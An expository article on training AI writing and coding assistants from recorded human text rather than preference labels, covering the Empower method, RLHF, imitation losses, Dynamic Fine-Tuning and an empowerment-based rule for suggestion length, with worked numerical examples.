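# Training AI Assistants to Reproduce What People Actually Wrote, Without Preference Labels

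## Assistants, recorded text and the accept-or-reject label

A writing or coding assistant uses a language model to suggest text to a person who is in the middle of writing. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests the next lines of a programmer's code, and similar tools complete emails and documents. Developers often improve the model by asking people which of its outputs they prefer, or by logging which suggestions users accept. They can also train it on recorded text, which is text or code that a person wrote and a system stored. The model receives the text up to some point and learns to produce what the writer put next, so nobody has to accept, reject or rank any suggestions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) states this idea most clearly. Its method, Empower, adds a rule for how much of the writer's text the assistant should learn to complete at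 a time.

### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes early OpenAI experiments with GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

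The prefix is the text that the model starts from, and a continuation is whatever follows it. Suppose a programmer has typed `def average(numbers):`, the opening line of a function that will compute an average. Given this prefix, a model might assign a probability of 1/2 to the token `return`, 1/4 to `if`, 1/8 to `total`, and 1/8 to the quotation marks that open a comment. (A real model would also spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens.) In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a rule that gives each possible next piece of text a probability is called a policy. People also have policies in this sense. The programmer is likelier to type some things next than others, but nobody can observe her exact probabilities, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model to approximate them.

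Suppose she types `if`. The negative log-likelihood of that token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 2 bits in base 2. It would have been 1 bit for `return` and 3 bits for `total`, so a higher value means less probable text. Logarithms turn products into sums, so if the model now gives `not` a probability of 1/2, the continuation `if not` has a probability of 1/8 and a negative log-likelihood of 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

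Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood over everything that might come next, with each option weighted by its probability. After the opening line it is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Further down the function, after `return sum(numbers) / len(`, the model might give `numbers` a probability of 15/16 and a single alternative 1/16. The entropy there is about 0.34 bits, which is low because one option is much more likely than the other. Entropy thus measures how open the choice is at a position in a text before anyone has typed there, whereas negative log-likelihood is calculated for a particular text.

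A model acquires its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a base model continues text rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a list of questions. This is a defect in a chatbot, but a completion assistant is meant to continue text, so fine-tuning has less to change. Fine-tuning must still teach the model which continuations suit the user and where a suggestion should stop.

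### One round with a completion assistant

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot worked in August 2022. When the programmer pauses, Copilot sends part of the code written so far to the language model and displays the model's continuation in grey at the cursor. The programmer can insert it with a shortcut such as the Tab key, dismiss it by pressing Escape or typing anything that differs from it, or page through up to three alternatives. The cycle repeats the next time the programmer pauses.

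Ellis and colleagues formalize the same loop. The state is the text so far, and the assistant's action is a suggestion. The human answers ACCEPT, REJECT or FINISH, and unless she answers FINISH, she adds some text of her own. The new state is the old text followed by her addition, with the suggestion between them if she accepted it.

Suppose the assistant proposes `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` directly under the opening line of the averaging function. The code is right for most lists, but it fails on an empty one, and the programmer wants to deal with that case first. She ignores the suggestion and goes on typing:

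```
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The log now contains a rejection, but the finished file contains the rejected line, word for word, two lines further down. Both records are accurate, because the log shows what she did with a suggestion at one moment and the file shows what she wanted at each place in the code.

An acceptance label records whether a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, and the acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that users accept. The rate varies widely between settings. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. In the user study by Ellis and colleagues, the acceptance rate stayed below 10% for both assistants tested.

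Companies differ in what they log besides the accept-or-reject decision. Jiang and colleagues worked with about 66,000 rounds that 113 developers at a large technology company produced over six months. Each entry includes the code before the cursor, the suggestion, the decision, the code the developer wrote before the next suggestion, and any changes to accepted code in the same interval. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a log that, for privacy, keeps lengths, timings and decisions but none of the code. A plain document contains the text but usually no record of timings or decisions.

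| | Company completion log | Log without code | Plain document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the cursor | yes | length only | yes, at every position |
| Suggestion | yes | length only | no |
| Accepted or rejected | yes | yes | no |
| What the writer put next | yes | no | yes, in its final form |
| Changes to accepted text | until the next suggestion | no | no |
| Timing | yes | yes | no |

Accepting a suggestion also doesn't always mean approving of it, but a log that stops at the keystroke records every acceptance as approval. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing between logged events. One category, "deferring thought for later", covered accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, with the intention of checking afterwards. Some programmers may also accept code to read it with syntax colouring,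 which the grey preview lacks, or accept several lines one by one before judging them together.

Documents are also easier to obtain than acceptance labels. Any position in a document yields a prefix and a recorded continuation, the text the writer put directly after that prefix, whether or not an assistant was running. Acceptance labels exist only where an assistant made a suggestion, and the companies that operate the assistants hold most of them. Mozannar and colleagues note that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, was trained on 54 million public GitHub repositories. No public log of acceptances is close to that size.

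### Preference feedback

Acceptance labels are one form of preference feedback, which is any human judgement of a model's outputs that is used for training. Developers more often collect such judgements deliberately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had paid workers converse with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the workers chose the more helpful one. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations and asked them to pick the best. They had first asked for scores, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

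In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for a response. The usual form, as Lambert sets it out, assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

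Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model is trained to fit its scores to the choices people made. The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from the model it started as, because without it the assistant ends up writing incoherent text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a reward model. It trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

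The judgements cost money, and people disagree about them. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a text and 60,000 for summarization. Bai and colleagues gathered about 118,000 for helpfulness alone, and their own choices matched their workers' only about 63% of the time. According to Lambert, data budgets of between $100,000 and $1 million kept many open research groups out of RLHF. Partly for such reasons, much of what is now called preference data involves no human judge. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, developers made 125,000 of the DPO pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a far smaller model of the same family, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

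### Imitation training and three kinds of human text

Imitation training adjusts a model to make the recorded continuation more probable given the prefix, which is equivalent to lowering the continuation's negative log-likelihood. Most of the literature on language models calls this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and work on robotics and control calls it behaviour cloning. Lambert points out that the training objective is the same as in pretraining. The data differ, and developers normally leave the prefix tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce only the continuation. He also notes that imitation trains a model token by token towards one specific text, while RLHF compares whole responses and can teach a model what to avoid.

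Imitation training usually comes first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then optimizing against that reward model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Imitation comes first because people can only compare answers usefully once a model produces them, though Bai and colleagues skipped the supervised stage. Ellis and colleagues suggest that training on recorded text could also replace part of the later stages, which would make human judgements of the assistant unnecessary for that part.

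Whether it can do so depends on the kind of text, and the human text used in imitation training comes from several sources. Demonstrations are texts that developers commission to train assistants. The writer knows that an assistant will learn from the text and writes the answer a good assistant ought to give, so a demonstration already contains a judgement about how an assistant should behave. No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples, was among the best such sets soon after the release of ChatGPT, though Lambert reports that large sets of model-written examples now work better on most tasks.

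User edits of model output also contain a judgment of that output. When a programmer accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it, the difference between the two versions indicates what she thought was wrong. The company log that Jiang and colleagues studied records these edits, and learning from them is a separate method.

Another kind of data is text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as emails, novels and code in a repository. Its writers were not addressing an assistant and had no view on what one should suggest. Ziegler and colleagues used such text in 2019, when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books before applying human preferences to its style. This kind of text is the main subject here and the hardest of the three to interpret as instruction. It shows what one person did at one place in a text, and concluding what an assistant should do there requires an added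 assumption.

Even the leading example, by Ellis and colleagues, used a language model in place of human writers, although they describe their method as one for text that humans wrote. Their training set consists of 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution by Google's Gemma-3-27B-it. They did not check whether the solutions passed the tests. People took part only after training, when 18 participants tried the assistant.

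## How recorded text replaces the label, and what each training step reinforces

A document contains no suggestions that a user could have accepted or rejected, so Ellis and colleagues construct one afterwards. They pick a position in the document uniformly at random, treat the text before it as what a user has on the screen, and train the assistant to output what the writer put next. No one ever saw this text as a suggestion, but because the words are the writer's own, Ellis and colleagues assume that she would have accepted it, and this assumption replaces the label.

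If the file with the averaging function is cut after the opening line, the prefix is `def average(numbers):` and the continuation begins with `if not numbers:`. If the cut falls inside the last line, after `len(`, the continuation begins with `numbers)`. Ellis and colleagues consider the difficult decision to be a separate one, how far the training example should run past the cut.

The procedure doesn't require annotators or anyone using an assistant, so it could use an archive of code from 2010. Unlike RLHF, it also doesn't require generating responses. The text already exists, so the model only has to compute the probability of each token. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) add in *PriFT* that imitation provides a dense signal. The model can learn from every token of the continuation, whereas an accept-or-reject decision provides a single bit of information about a whole suggestion.

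### Writing a text and accepting it

The assumption is plausible, since a suggestion that matches what the user was about to type is at least the right text. But accepting a suggestion has a cost that writing does not. The user has to stop, read it, and check it against what she had in mind. Ellis and colleagues recognize this cost in the discounted pass rate, a measure they use to compare assistants in simulation. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and a program that passes scores

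0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

Typing 100 tokens lowers the score by about 5%, while reading and accepting 100 suggested tokens lowers it by about 1%. Reading a suggestion always lowers the score, but it spares the user the typing only when the suggestion is right, so with these constants a suggestion is worth reading if its chance of being right is above roughly one in five. Ellis and colleagues chose the constants rather than measuring them, reasoning that checking is often easier than writing. But a subtle condition can take longer to check than to type, so a programmer might reasonably dismiss a suggested line and then type the same line herself.

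Copilot makes suggestions when the programmer pauses, but a random cut can also fall in the middle of a line she typed without hesitating. A correct suggestion there could arrive too late to help her. At a pause, she may not have decided what to write, so the recorded continuation depends on thinking she hadn't yet done. If an assistant had shown her that text then, she might have rejected it.

Ellis and colleagues do not test the assumption directly, and their experiments are only loosely relevant to it. Gemma-3-27B-it, which had written the training solutions, also played the user in the main simulation, so the writer and the judge had the same tendencies. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the user instead, Empower still solved more problems than the other assistants and had a higher discounted pass rate. The people in the user study judged an assistant's output rather than their own text.

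The assumption is safest where the text is predictable. After `len(`, almost any programmer would type `numbers)` and could check it at a glance. In a summary for lay readers, Ellis and colleagues describe their training data as text that the model is confident "every human would write". When everyone would write the same text, it matters much less who wrote the recorded version and who is reading the suggestion.

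Recorded text also doesn't show what else the writer would have accepted. Someone who typed `if not numbers:` might also have accepted `if len(numbers) == 0:`, because both check whether a list is empty. An acceptance log can contain a positive label for a line the user would not have written herself, but a document contains only one acceptable continuation at each position. Training on the document still changes the probabilities of the other continuations, in a way that follows from the loss.

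### The loss and its gradient

For a prefix *x* and a recorded continuation made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, imitation training minimizes the negative log-likelihood

L = −Σ_t log *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_(t−1)),

averaged over all the training examples. The assumed acceptance does not appear in the formula. If the writers would have rejected a third of these texts as suggestions, the training would run in exactly the same way.

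A single token is enough to show what a training step does. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit and written *z*, and converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*_i = e^(*z*_i) / Σ_j e^(*z*_j).

With natural logarithms, the loss on the recorded token *y* is −*z*_y + log Σ_j e^(*z*_j). Its derivative with respect to a logit *z*_i is *p*_i − 1 if *i* is the recorded token and *p*_i otherwise. Training moves in the opposite direction to the derivative, so it raises the recorded token's logit by 1 − *p*_y and lowers every other logit by *p*_i, each multiplied by a small step size. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding formula for a family of losses.

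Suppose a programmer counting items in a loop has typed `count` and continues with `+= 1`. She could have written `= count + 1`, which has the same effect on a number. The model gave `+=` a probability of 0.2, `=` a probability of 0.5, and everything else, treated here as one option, a probability of 0.3.

| Next token | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after a step of size 0.1 |
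|---|---|---|---|
| `+=` (recorded) | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.22 |
| `=` (equally good) | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| everything else | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.30 |

Training pushes the equally good alternative down hardest, because the downward push on a token is equal to the probability the model gave it. The quality of the token has no effect. A syntax error to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 receives a push of only −0.001. (In practice training changes the model's weights, which affect many logits at once, so the real changes are less tidy than in the table.)

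### Matching the frequencies of many writers

This defect is less serious than one example suggests, because the model trains on many writers, and some of them will have written `= count + 1`. Suppose ten programmers reach the same point, and six continue with `=`, three with `+=`, and one with something else. The push on `=` is +0.5 for each of the six who chose it and −0.5 for each of the other four, which averages +0.1. The average push on `+=` is also +0.1, and on everything else it is −0.2. The good alternative, `=`, therefore gains probability overall, even though four of the ten examples reduced it.

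In general, if a share *q*_i of the writers choose option *i*, the average push on its logit is *q*_i − *p*_i. The pushes cancel when the model gives every option the same probability as the share of writers who chose it, which here means 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, express the same result as a minimization of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the writers' distribution to the model's,

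KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ_i *q*_i log(*q*_i / *p*_i).

The average loss is the entropy of the writers' choices plus the divergence of the model's distribution from the writers'. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence.

The averaging depends on the model seeing several writers in the same situation, but they seldom share an exact prefix. Thousands of files contain a line that begins with `count`, but a prefix that includes the preceding page of code is probably unique. Ellis and colleagues use one solution for each contest problem and cut each solution once. Frequencies can still average out across similar prefixes because the model uses the same weights for all of them. However, if a developer trains for a long time on a small collection, the model can learn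 to tell the prefixes apart. Since it has seen only one continuation of each, the loss is then lowest if it gives that continuation a probability of 1 and equally good ones a probability of 0.

### Imitation as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward

The same gradient has a second reading, which has led to a proposed correction. In reinforcement learning the assistant writes a continuation *y* itself and receives a reward *r*(*y*). Training then moves the model's weights along the policy gradient,

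E[*r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)],

where ∇log *p*(*y*) is the change in the weights that makes *y* more probable, and E stands for the average over continuations that the model generates. Imitation training involves no generation. It simply moves along ∇log *p*(*y*\*), where *y*\* is the recorded continuation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, bring this into the form of a policy gradient by summing over all possible continuations, of which only *y*\* counts, and then multiplying and dividing by *p*(*y*):

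∇log *p*(*y*\*) = Σ_y *p*(*y*) × (1[*y* = *y*\*] / *p*(*y*)) × ∇log *p*(*y*) = E[(1[*y* = *y*\*] / *p*(*y*)) ∇log *p*(*y*)].

The term 1[*y* = *y*\*] is 1 if the generated text matches the recorded text exactly and 0 otherwise. Imitation training is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with this term as the reward, weighted by 1/*p*. The weight is 5 if the recorded continuation had a probability of 0.2, and 100 if it had a probability of 0.01. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains the same derivation for single tokens.

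In any one example, the exact-match reward is zero for both `= count + 1` and a syntax error, which is the problem with unrecorded alternatives again. Wu and colleagues are more concerned that the weight makes the gradient excessively large when the model gives the recorded text a low probability, which they argue destabilizes training and leads the model to overfit rare examples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this objection in terms of variance, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

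That objection would apply if a developer generated continuations and waited for exact matches. A model that gives the recorded text a probability of 0.01 would produce it about once in a hundred attempts, so a weight of 100 would apply about once in a hundred attempts and average out to 1. Imitation training computes that average directly, without sampling, so it avoids the variance that such rare, large weights would cause. In the formula from Li and colleagues, the push on the recorded token's logit is also limited to 1 − *p*, which never exceeds 1.

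The weight is still useful for comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward and no weight would raise the recorded token's logit by *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.16 at a probability of 0.2 and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. Imitation training raises it by 0.8 and 0.99, which is 5 and 100 times as much. Imitation therefore lets the least probable text influence the model much more than reinforcement learning does. Whether this is a fault depends on why the model gave the text a low probability. The writer may have made a mistake, chosen an odd phrase, or known something the model had not yet learned.

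### Weighting each token by its probability

Wu and colleagues treat the extra influence as a fault and remove it. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each recorded token by the probability the model currently gives it, and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. Since *p* × ∇log *p* = ∇*p*, this amounts to maximizing the recorded token's probability instead of its logarithm. In the counting example, the pushes shrink from +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 to +0.16, −0.10 and −0.06, but the equally good alternative still receives the largest downward push.

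In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five sets of harder problems, averaging over 16 attempts. DFT beat ordinary imitation on average for every model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 15.9% of the problems before training, 18.0% after imitation and 31.6% after DFT. Imitation made the models worse on some of the hardest sets. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on Olympiad Bench fell from 15.9% to 12.6% after imitation but rose to 27.1% after DFT. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability of the whole text, which left the average at 15.8%. The probability of a long text is so small that this weighting leaves almost no training signal.

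Wu and colleagues obtained similar results on programming. Imitation lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. This experiment used preference feedback indirectly, because they trained on the highest-rated response to each of 10,000 prompts in an existing collection. Imitation did better on factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, raising accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They explain that DFT reinforces answers to which a model already assigns high probability, which does not help when the model has not learned the facts.

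In a 2026 conference paper, Li and colleagues developed this exception into a general account. They compared the logarithmic loss with a loss of −*p*, which they describe as essentially equivalent to DFT, on tasks that the models knew well, partly or hardly at all. They measured familiarity by the average probability that a model gave to the training text before fine-tuning. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles involving large letters drawn with keyboard characters. In mathematics, the 7B model scored 22.7% with the logarithmic loss and 36.5% with −*p*, close to the 23.6% and 37.2% that Wu and colleagues had found. In medicine, the two losses gave similar scores. On the puzzles, the logarithmic loss gave higher scores for all four models, though only one of them learned to solve a substantial share.

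The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Those for mathematics, code and factual questions come from Wu and colleagues, and those for medicine and letter puzzles from Li and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Before training | Imitation | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
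| Code (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Medical reasoning | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Factual questions | not stated | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues also tested a version of the logarithmic loss that skips every token with a probability below 0.2. On mathematics with the 7B model, it reached 38.2%, slightly better than −*p*. This casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' explanation. If skipping a minority of improbable tokens works as well as cancelling the 1/*p* weight everywhere, the gain probably comes from ignoring those tokens, and the theory of rewards is one way to derive a rule that does this. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same trade-off on synthetic data. DFT's accuracy drops less between the training data and new data,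 but its capacity to fit very complex examples is limited.

Wang and colleagues found another problem with DFT. It computes its weights from the model it is training, so a token that starts with a high probability receives a large weight, becomes more probable, and then receives an even larger weight. When they trained a model on 10,000 medical exam questions, the correlation between the model's current and original probabilities fell to about 0.8 early in the run. The tokens that were most probable at the start moved close to certainty, and the least probable moved towards zero. To prevent this, they compute the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points, which suggests that DFT had narrowed the range of answers the model produced.

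They also trained models on only half of the tokens in the medical data. Training on the half to which the original model assigned lower probability gave 35.7% accuracy, against 30.6% for the more probable half. Li and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where training on only the most probable tenth of tokens worked best. Both findings fit the view that improbable tokens are mostly noise in a familiar subject but contain much of what there is to learn in a less familiar one.

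This is a problem for a completion assistant because a user's recorded text is familiar in some places and unfamiliar in others. A model trained on millions of public repositories can predict most of a company's code, but it will at first assign low probability to the names of the company's internal functions or its rule for reporting errors. The model can learn these only from the company's own files, and DFT would give them very little weight. The benchmarks would not reveal this loss, since they mostly grade a final answer or run a program, and they accept any wording that leads to the right result. Wu and colleagues found that the words DFT left with the lowest probabilities were mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A mathematical solution can be correct without a particular "let", but the exact wording matters more when an assistant completes an email,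 because the user sees it.

### A typical writer and the best writer

Weighting the tokens also changes the model's final probabilities. In the counting example, 60% of writers chose `=` and 30% chose `+=`. Under ordinary imitation, the average push on `+=` was +0.1, because the model's probability for it was below the writers' share. Under DFT, with the same starting probabilities, the average push on `+=` is about −0.02, and only `=` gains. DFT maximizes the average probability of the recorded token, which is the chance of an exact match, and that chance is highest when the model always produces the most common option. Taking the weights from a frozen model gives an intermediate result, in which each option's final probability is proportional to its share of writers multiplied by its original probability.

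| Next token | Starting probability | Share of writers | After imitation | After weighting from a frozen model | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=` | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |
| `+=` | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| everything else | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

(These are the values at which the average pushes vanish if training continues indefinitely. A real run stops earlier.)

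The choice between two versions of a piece of code matters more when one has a bug than when both simply add 1 to a number. Suppose that after `def average(numbers):`, six in ten programmers go straight to `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`, which fails on an empty list, three in ten handle the empty list first, and one in ten does something else. An assistant that matches these frequencies would propose the version with the bug six times in ten, and after DFT it would propose that version every time. The calculation uses the number of people who wrote each version and, where there are weights, the probability that a model gave it, but not whether the code works. A reward for passing tests, or a user's consistent preference for the careful version, would move probability towards the version that handles the empty list.

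Imitating a typical writer is more useful than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the frequencies depend on the prefix, so a model that starts from a carefully written file matches what people do in similar files, where they may well check for empty lists more often than other programmers do. Second, the assistant can avoid mistakes that only a few programmers make. If nine programmers in ten get a certain line right, an assistant that samples from its probabilities gets it wrong one time in ten, but one that always shows its most probable continuation never makes that mistake. That makes it more reliable on that line than the average programmer it imitates, though it cannot correct a mistake that most of them make.

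Xiao and colleagues describe a further difficulty that arises when the model cannot match the writers exactly. Suppose 90% of writers are evenly divided between two good continuations and the other 10% make a slip. One model gives each good continuation a probability of 0.30 and the slip 0.40. Another gives the good continuations 0.80 and 0.19 and the slip 0.01. The second model is clearly a better source of suggestions, but imitation training favours the first because it diverges from the writers by 0.33 bits, compared with 0.52 for the second. The loss rises steeply when a model gives a low probability to something people wrote, and much less when it gives a high probability to something they rarely wrote. Imitation therefore tends to spread probability over everything in the recordings, including the slips.

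If the divergence is reversed, so that it averages over what the model would write instead of what the writers wrote, the second model now scores better, at 0.39 bits to the first model's 0.45. Xiao and colleagues train towards this reversed divergence by contrasting recorded text with the model's own text. Doing so helps only if the model can't fit the data perfectly. As they acknowledge, a model that could match the writers perfectly would have the same probabilities under either divergence, and would make the slip one time in ten. If most writers had made the slip, the reversed divergence would favour a model that concentrates on it.

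## Choosing how much of the recording to imitate

A recorded continuation runs to the end of the document, so a developer has to choose where each training example stops. Examples normally end with a stop token, which ends the suggestion, and the assistant learns when to produce it just as it learns any other token. If every example ran to the end of the file, the assistant would try to write the rest of the program whenever the programmer paused. Ellis and colleagues write that when suggestions are long, users often accept a large block of code and then spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

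The discounted pass rate, which treats reading a token as a fifth as much work as typing one, gives a rough idea of the best length for a suggestion. Suppose a suggestion is useful only if every token is right, and each token has the same chance *p* of being right if the ones before it are. A suggestion of *k* tokens then saves typing *k* tokens with probability *p*^*k*, but reading it always takes as much work as typing *k*/5 tokens. The average net saving, in typed tokens, is *k* × *p*^*k* − *k*/5.

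| Chance per token | 3 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −3.8 | −6.0 |

Thirty tokens are worth more than twice as much as 10 where the code is nearly certain, but even 10 do more harm than good where each token has a probability of 0.80. Most programs contain both kinds of passage, so no single length suits a whole file.

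### Fixed and random lengths

The simplest rules set a length that doesn't depend on the text. Ellis and colleagues trained some assistants on either the first 10 or the first 20 tokens after the cut, followed by a stop token. They expected this to produce correct suggestions that were short enough not to assume much about the programmer's intentions. They trained others on a random length between 1 and 30 tokens, to avoid tying the assistant to one length.

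All of these rules place the stop token without regard to the code. An assistant trained to imitate 10 tokens learns to stop after the tenth, which may fall in the middle of a variable name or just after an opening bracket. With random lengths, the chance of stopping rises from 1/30 after the first token to 1/16 after the fifteenth and to certainty after the thirtieth.

The training examples also include every decision the writer made within the window. If she typed `if not numbers:` where most people would have typed `return`, the assistant is trained to predict that decision as well as the colon that follows it. It will often be wrong about real decisions, and one wrong token can spoil the whole suggestion.

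### Empower's threshold

Empower chooses a different length for each example. A language model, written π̂ and called the likelihood estimator, computes how probable the recorded continuation is. The training example then consists of the longest stretch whose negative log-likelihood stays below a threshold η:

*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ π̂(next *i* tokens | prefix) < η.

This is equivalent to taking the longest stretch whose probability is above 2^−η. The main simulation used η = 0.32, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.80.

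Suppose the cut in the averaging function falls after `if not numbers`, and the estimator gives the next four tokens these probabilities:

| Recorded token | Probability | Probability of the stretch so far | Negative log-likelihood so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `:` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| line break and indentation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| `return` | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| `0` | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

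The first three tokens stay below the threshold and the fourth crosses it. The assistant therefore learns to add the colon, the new line and `return`, and then stop. The programmer decides whether the average of an empty list should be 0, `None` or an error.

Both the paper and the project page by Ellis and colleagues give the cutoff as 2^−η, so the logarithm is to base 2. This matters when reimplementing the method because machine-learning libraries usually return natural logarithms. A program that compared those directly with 0.32 would set the cutoff at a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.80, though it would still keep three tokens in the example above.

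The length depends on how predictable the text is. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the rule keeps 22 tokens, and if every token has a probability of 0.90, it keeps two. If the first token's probability is below 0.80, no stretch qualifies. It is natural to treat such a position as an example of suggesting nothing, but the equation doesn't specify whether the developer should include it or leave it out.

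The rule also does not depend on the tokens after the stopping point. Suppose the 11 tokens after `return 0`, which make up the last line of the function, were nearly certain. Suggesting all 15 tokens would be right about half the time and would save 4.8 typed tokens on average by the formula above, compared with 2.0 for suggesting only the first three. A developer who cared only about saving typing would train the assistant to guess the `0` and continue. Ellis and colleagues still want the assistant to stop before the `0`, because they think the person should make that decision, and they derive the rule from a measure of how much a person's actions matter.

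### From empowerment to the threshold

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. The original definition, which Ellis and colleagues take from a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, measures the greatest influence that a sequence of actions could have on a later state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed empowerment as an aim for assistants. Their assistant tries to increase a person's control over the environment without having to work out what the person wants, which is difficult when there are many possible goals. In 2024, Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants with a version called effective empowerment, which depends on what the person is likely to do, and tested it on synthetic benchmarks and on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner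 (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, argue that an assistant that pursues empowerment can take power away from people.

Effective empowerment is a mutual information, which measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. For two quantities A and B,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A | B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. If B reveals A completely, the mutual information is the whole of H(A), and if B reveals nothing about A, it is zero.

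For a person writing text, A is the next token she would type and B is the future text. Her empowerment at a given point, with everything conditional on the text so far, is

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text).

The last term cannot be negative, so her empowerment is at most H(next token). In the example, the colon has a probability of 0.98. If there is only one alternative, the entropy of the next token is about 0.14 bits, so her choice at that point can influence the rest of the program by at most that much. At the return value, with `0` at 0.60 and `None` at 0.40, the limit is 0.97 bits.

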